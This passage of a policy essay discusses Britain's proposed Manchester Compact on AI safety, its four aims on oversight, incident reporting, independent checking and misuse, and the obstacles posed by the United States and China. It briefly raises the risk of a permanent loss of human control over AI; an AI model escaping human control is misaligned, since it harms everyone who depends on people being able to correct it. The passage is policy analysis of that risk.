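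Britain is trying to get an agreement before a disaster happens. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a Manchester Compact on AI safety, which Britain wants to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes both host countries as well as India, Brazil, Indonesia and the African Union, which would give many badly exposed people some representation.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should be used for science and medicine and kept from bad actors.

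The main principle is that humans must always keep control of AI. This is a sensible place to start because a permanent loss of control would hurt the host countries about as much as any others. That makes it closer to Barrett's case than a pandemic or a cyberattack would be. But the threshold is still unknown. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

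Uneven harm is relevant mainly to the proposal's fourth aim, on bad actors, and the proposal doesn't yet specify who would pay to protect poorer countries or compensate them. It does offer other governments the institute's help with testing models, which is a modest non-cash incentive to cooperate. The aim on reporting would help exposed countries more if developers had to tell the government of any country they harmed, not only their own.

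*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker. His government will seek an international agreement on AI regulation before introducing its own AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). Waiting may reassure companies that Britain won't act alone, but it means Britain can't yet show other countries a working example.

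Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. An earlier Chatham House analysis explains why that will be difficult. The United States sees little reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home if it wants to, and China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models. The third aim, independent checking, conflicts directly with China's objection. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, which should show how much checking Britain intends to ask for.
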